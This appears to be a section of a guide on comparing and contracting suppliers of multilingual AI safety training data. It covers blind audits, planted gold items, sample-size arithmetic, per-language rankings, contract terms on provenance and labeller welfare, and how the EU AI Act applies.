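1. **Give every supplier the same brief.** This includes the harm definitions, the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the deadline and the budget. Half the work could start from shared English seeds, which makes the results easy to compare. The other half should be new prompts written in each language, because a supplier that only translates well might otherwise look as good as one that knows the local harms.

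2. **Hide the suppliers' names.** File formats, prompt numbers and repeated opening phrases can still reveal who wrote an item, so someone outside the grading team should convert everything to one format and shuffle it.

3. **Draw a random sample in each language.** The buyer should choose the items after delivery, since a supplier that picks its own sample will presumably pick good work. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, also warn against estimating an error rate from items that software has marked as suspicious, because these aren't typical of the dataset.

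4. **Plant items with known answers.** *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists such "gold examples" and attention checks as normal quality control for crowd work. In an audit, they measure the graders. Suppose graders find errors in 2% of the items in both French and Thai, but catch 90% of the planted errors in French and 60% in Thai. If they raise no false alarms, the true error rates are about 2.2% and 3.3%.

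5. **Have two native speakers grade each item separately.** A third person settles disagreements, and the buyer keeps all the original grades.

6. **Score different errors separately.** A spelling mistake in a refusal does little damage, while dangerous instructions with a "safe" label could teach a model to comply. Suppose one supplier has 30 spelling mistakes and 2 wrong harm labels, and another has 5 and 15. The second has fewer errors in total, but its data are probably worse for safety.

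7. **Train a small model on each supplier's data.** The base model, the number of examples and the training settings should all be the same. The buyer then tests each version for jailbreaks and over-refusal, in English and in every purchased language, with prompts that no supplier wrote or saw.

The planted items in step 4 must come from the buyer, because a set that a supplier built can't serve as a secret test of that supplier. *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*, by Toloka, another data supplier that worked on AILuminate, mentions a "golden set" of 200 prompts that Toloka built with a team of experts. Such a set helps a supplier train its own staff.

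*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes expert checks as the industry's main method of quality control for preference data, and proposes instead checking whether labellers are consistent with themselves. Giving some items to the same person twice is cheap and doesn't require a correct answer. This check works best alongside planted items with known answers, because someone who labels everything "safe" would pass it.

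The training step is the only one that measures what the buyer wants, but it is the hardest to interpret. Harmless fine-tuning alone can change how often a model refuses, so the buyer needs a control model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next, so each model should be trained more than once. Three runs for each of three suppliers and the control make 12 runs, which is affordable with a small model. If results differ as much between runs for one supplier as they do between suppliers, the test hasn't shown which supplier is best.

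A buyer could also run the test at equal cost instead of equal size. A supplier that charges twice as much per prompt would then provide half as many examples, and the comparison would show whether the higher quality is worth the price.

### How many items should the graders check?

The answer depends on how small a difference matters. Suppose the buyer wants to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The usual formula for two independent samples is:

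items per supplier = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)²

The first two numbers come from the 5% and 80% requirements. The result is about 1,140 items per supplier in each language, or about 31,000 items in total for three suppliers and nine languages.

If two graders each spent a minute on every item, grading would take roughly 1,030 hours, or under four hours per person for a team of 285. Disputed items and careful comparison with an English original would take longer. An audit on the scale RWS describes could easily be large enough, so the missing error rates are a bigger obstacle to judging it than its probable sample size.

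Small samples are common. Klie and colleagues note that projects often choose a sample size without a statistical reason and report an error rate without a margin of error. For AILuminate, 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism. If those prompts were spread evenly over three main suppliers and four languages, each combination would have roughly 40 to 60. If 4% of a supplier's prompts were faulty, a random sample of 50 would include none of the faulty ones about 13% of the time. A check of this size can reveal a very high error rate, but it can't rank suppliers with low error rates.

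The 31,000 figure may be too low. Three suppliers in nine languages make 27 pairwise comparisons, and one or two of these would appear to show a difference by chance even if the suppliers were equally good. A strict correction for this roughly doubles the sample, to about 2,270 items per supplier and language.

Templates also reduce the amount of information. If each template produces ten prompts and any error affects all ten, the buyer learns only as much from 1,140 prompts as from 114 independent ones. The buyer should therefore sample templates and take one prompt from each.

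A buyer that cares only about the data already delivered needs fewer checks when the delivery is small. If each supplier delivers 2,000 items per language, checking about 725 of them would be enough, because the sample covers a large part of the delivery. The same sample would predict the quality of the next delivery less reliably.

After choosing a supplier, the buyer only has to decide whether to accept or reject each delivery, which doesn't require a precise error rate. Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing, and report that it can require up to 50% fewer checks for the same statistical guarantees. The buyer sets an acceptable error rate and a higher, unacceptable one. If these are 1% and 5%, for example, it could check 132 random items from a large delivery and reject it if more than three are wrong. This plan rejects fewer than 5% of deliveries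 with a 1% error rate and accepts fewer than 10% of those with a 5% error rate.

Acceptance sampling could either accept or reject a delivery with an error rate between 1% and 5%. It is therefore better suited to checking regular deliveries, such as those Toloka sent to MLCommons each week, than to choosing between suppliers of similar quality.

### Why one overall ranking can mislead

These invented error rates show what can happen when suppliers differ by language:

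| Supplier | Hindi | Thai | French | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 2% | 4.0% |
| B | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4.0% |
| C | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3.7% |

Supplier C has the lowest average error rate but the highest error rate in Hindi. A company whose users mostly speak Hindi should prefer A. If 80% of its users speak Hindi, 10% speak French and 10% speak Thai, the weighted error rate is 1.9% for A and 5.3% for C. A company that needs all three languages equally could buy Hindi and French data from A and Thai data from C, for an average error rate of 1.7%.

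The RWS audit found differences of this kind. Rankings can also be unstable, as Migone's ranking of models was. The buyer should retest the winner in each language on a fresh sample, because choosing the lowest of three measured rates tends to favour a supplier that was lucky in the first sample.

Two suppliers that split the work by language may interpret "harmful" differently, so a model trained on their data could refuse a request in Thai that it answers in Hindi. They would need the same guidelines, and both should label some of the same translated items so the buyer can see whether their standards match.

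A supplier's reputation for other data is a poor substitute for this comparison. Scale AI and Translated managed the annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences, but the researchers removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers before the annotators saw them. The dataset may be excellent, but it is little evidence of how either company would handle safety data.

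### What to put in the contract

**Provenance.** A supplier should record how it produced each item, not just describe the dataset as "native" or "human-written". Tattle's report is a useful model:

| How Tattle made its Hindi prompts | Hate | Sex-related crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts wrote the whole prompt | 359 | 493 |
| Staff developed experts' stereotypes into prompts | 223 | Not listed |
| Staff wrote the prompt | Not listed | 96 |
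| Staff filled in templates | 419 | 274 |
| Staff varied the punctuation or symbols | Not listed | 50 |
| A language model wrote the prompt | Not listed | 17 |
| A language model wrote a template, which staff completed | Not listed | 83 |

Experts wrote 852 of the 2,014 prompts in full, or 42%. "Created with local experts" is a fair description of the project, but it doesn't mean that experts wrote every prompt. Tattle also discloses that the experts didn't review one another's prompts, because of limited time and money. Its own staff reviewed them all.

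The 31 fields in the slice audit by Onuoha and colleagues could serve as the record for each language. The contract should also require an identifier for the seed or template behind every item, so the buyer can count distinct ideas and keep training and test seeds separate.

**Subcontracting.** The company that signs the contract may not employ the people who do the work. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports hiring outside annotators through a company called KODA.AI after a competitive tender. Toxic and adversarial prompts were reserved for specially trained annotators from NASK, a Polish research institute. A buyer can require the same separation and ask for the name of every subcontractor in each language, since two suppliers that hire the same few Thai freelancers aren't independent sources.

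**Model-written text.** MLCommons required its suppliers to disclose whether a language model had generated or translated any part of a prompt. The contract should also require the model's name and version. RWS's *AI's language gap is closing* (2026) reports that the quality of multilingual text from leading models can change unpredictably between releases. RWS benefits from this claim because it sells human review, but recording the version takes almost no effort. The buyer should also ban labellers from using models without disclosing it. Both suppliers for *HelpSteer3-Preference* took measures to prevent this.

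**Exclusive use.** If a supplier resells test prompts, the prompts could end up in other developers' training data and inflate later scores on the test. MLCommons's contracts prohibited suppliers from licensing its prompts to anyone else. Exclusivity matters less for training data, where a buyer might accept shared data at a lower price.

**Labeller welfare.** Tattle budgeted for psychological support and offered it at the end of its six workshops. Some participants used it. Participants said the work had taken a toll, especially the three workshops on sex-related crimes, which took place within 12 days. A contract should make support available from the first day, limit hours on disturbing material and let people skip an item without losing pay.

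How contributors work together can also matter. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026), a study of Tattle's methods, describes contributors writing in small groups and building on one another's ideas. This may be less isolating than reading abuse alone, but it also makes the prompts less independent of one another.

Labellers need a way to complain without going through their immediate manager. Scale AI has a hotline for anonymous reports, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference*. A buyer could ask how many complaints labellers made on its own project and what the supplier did about them.

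The buyer needs the right to inspect each delivery, reject any batch that fails the agreed test and have the supplier redo it at no charge. A new subcontractor, a new model or revised guidelines should trigger a full re-audit of the affected languages. Otherwise, a supplier could use its best people for the trial and cheaper ones afterwards.

### Which standards and laws apply?

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. It gives buyers and suppliers shared terms, quality measures and procedures, including some for labelling. The standards are voluntary and don't set a maximum error rate for safety data, so the contract still needs to specify one.

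The EU AI Act places its duties mainly on the companies that develop AI systems and models, rather than their data suppliers. Article 10 requires the training and test data for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also take account of where and in what setting people will use the system, which could make language coverage relevant. Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

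Under the EU AI Act, a general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system in itself, but developers of general-purpose models have had other duties since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires most of them to document the type and origin of their training and test data and how they selected it, and all of them to publish a summary of the training content. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Article 55 also requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. The Act doesn't require a separate safety test in each language.

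A developer can't document where its data came from if the supplier kept no record, so the provenance terms help with legal compliance as well as quality. *PLLuM* states that its annotation process complied with the Act. When a supplier makes a similar claim about data for sale, the buyer should ask which article the claim refers to, because most of these duties will still fall on the buyer.
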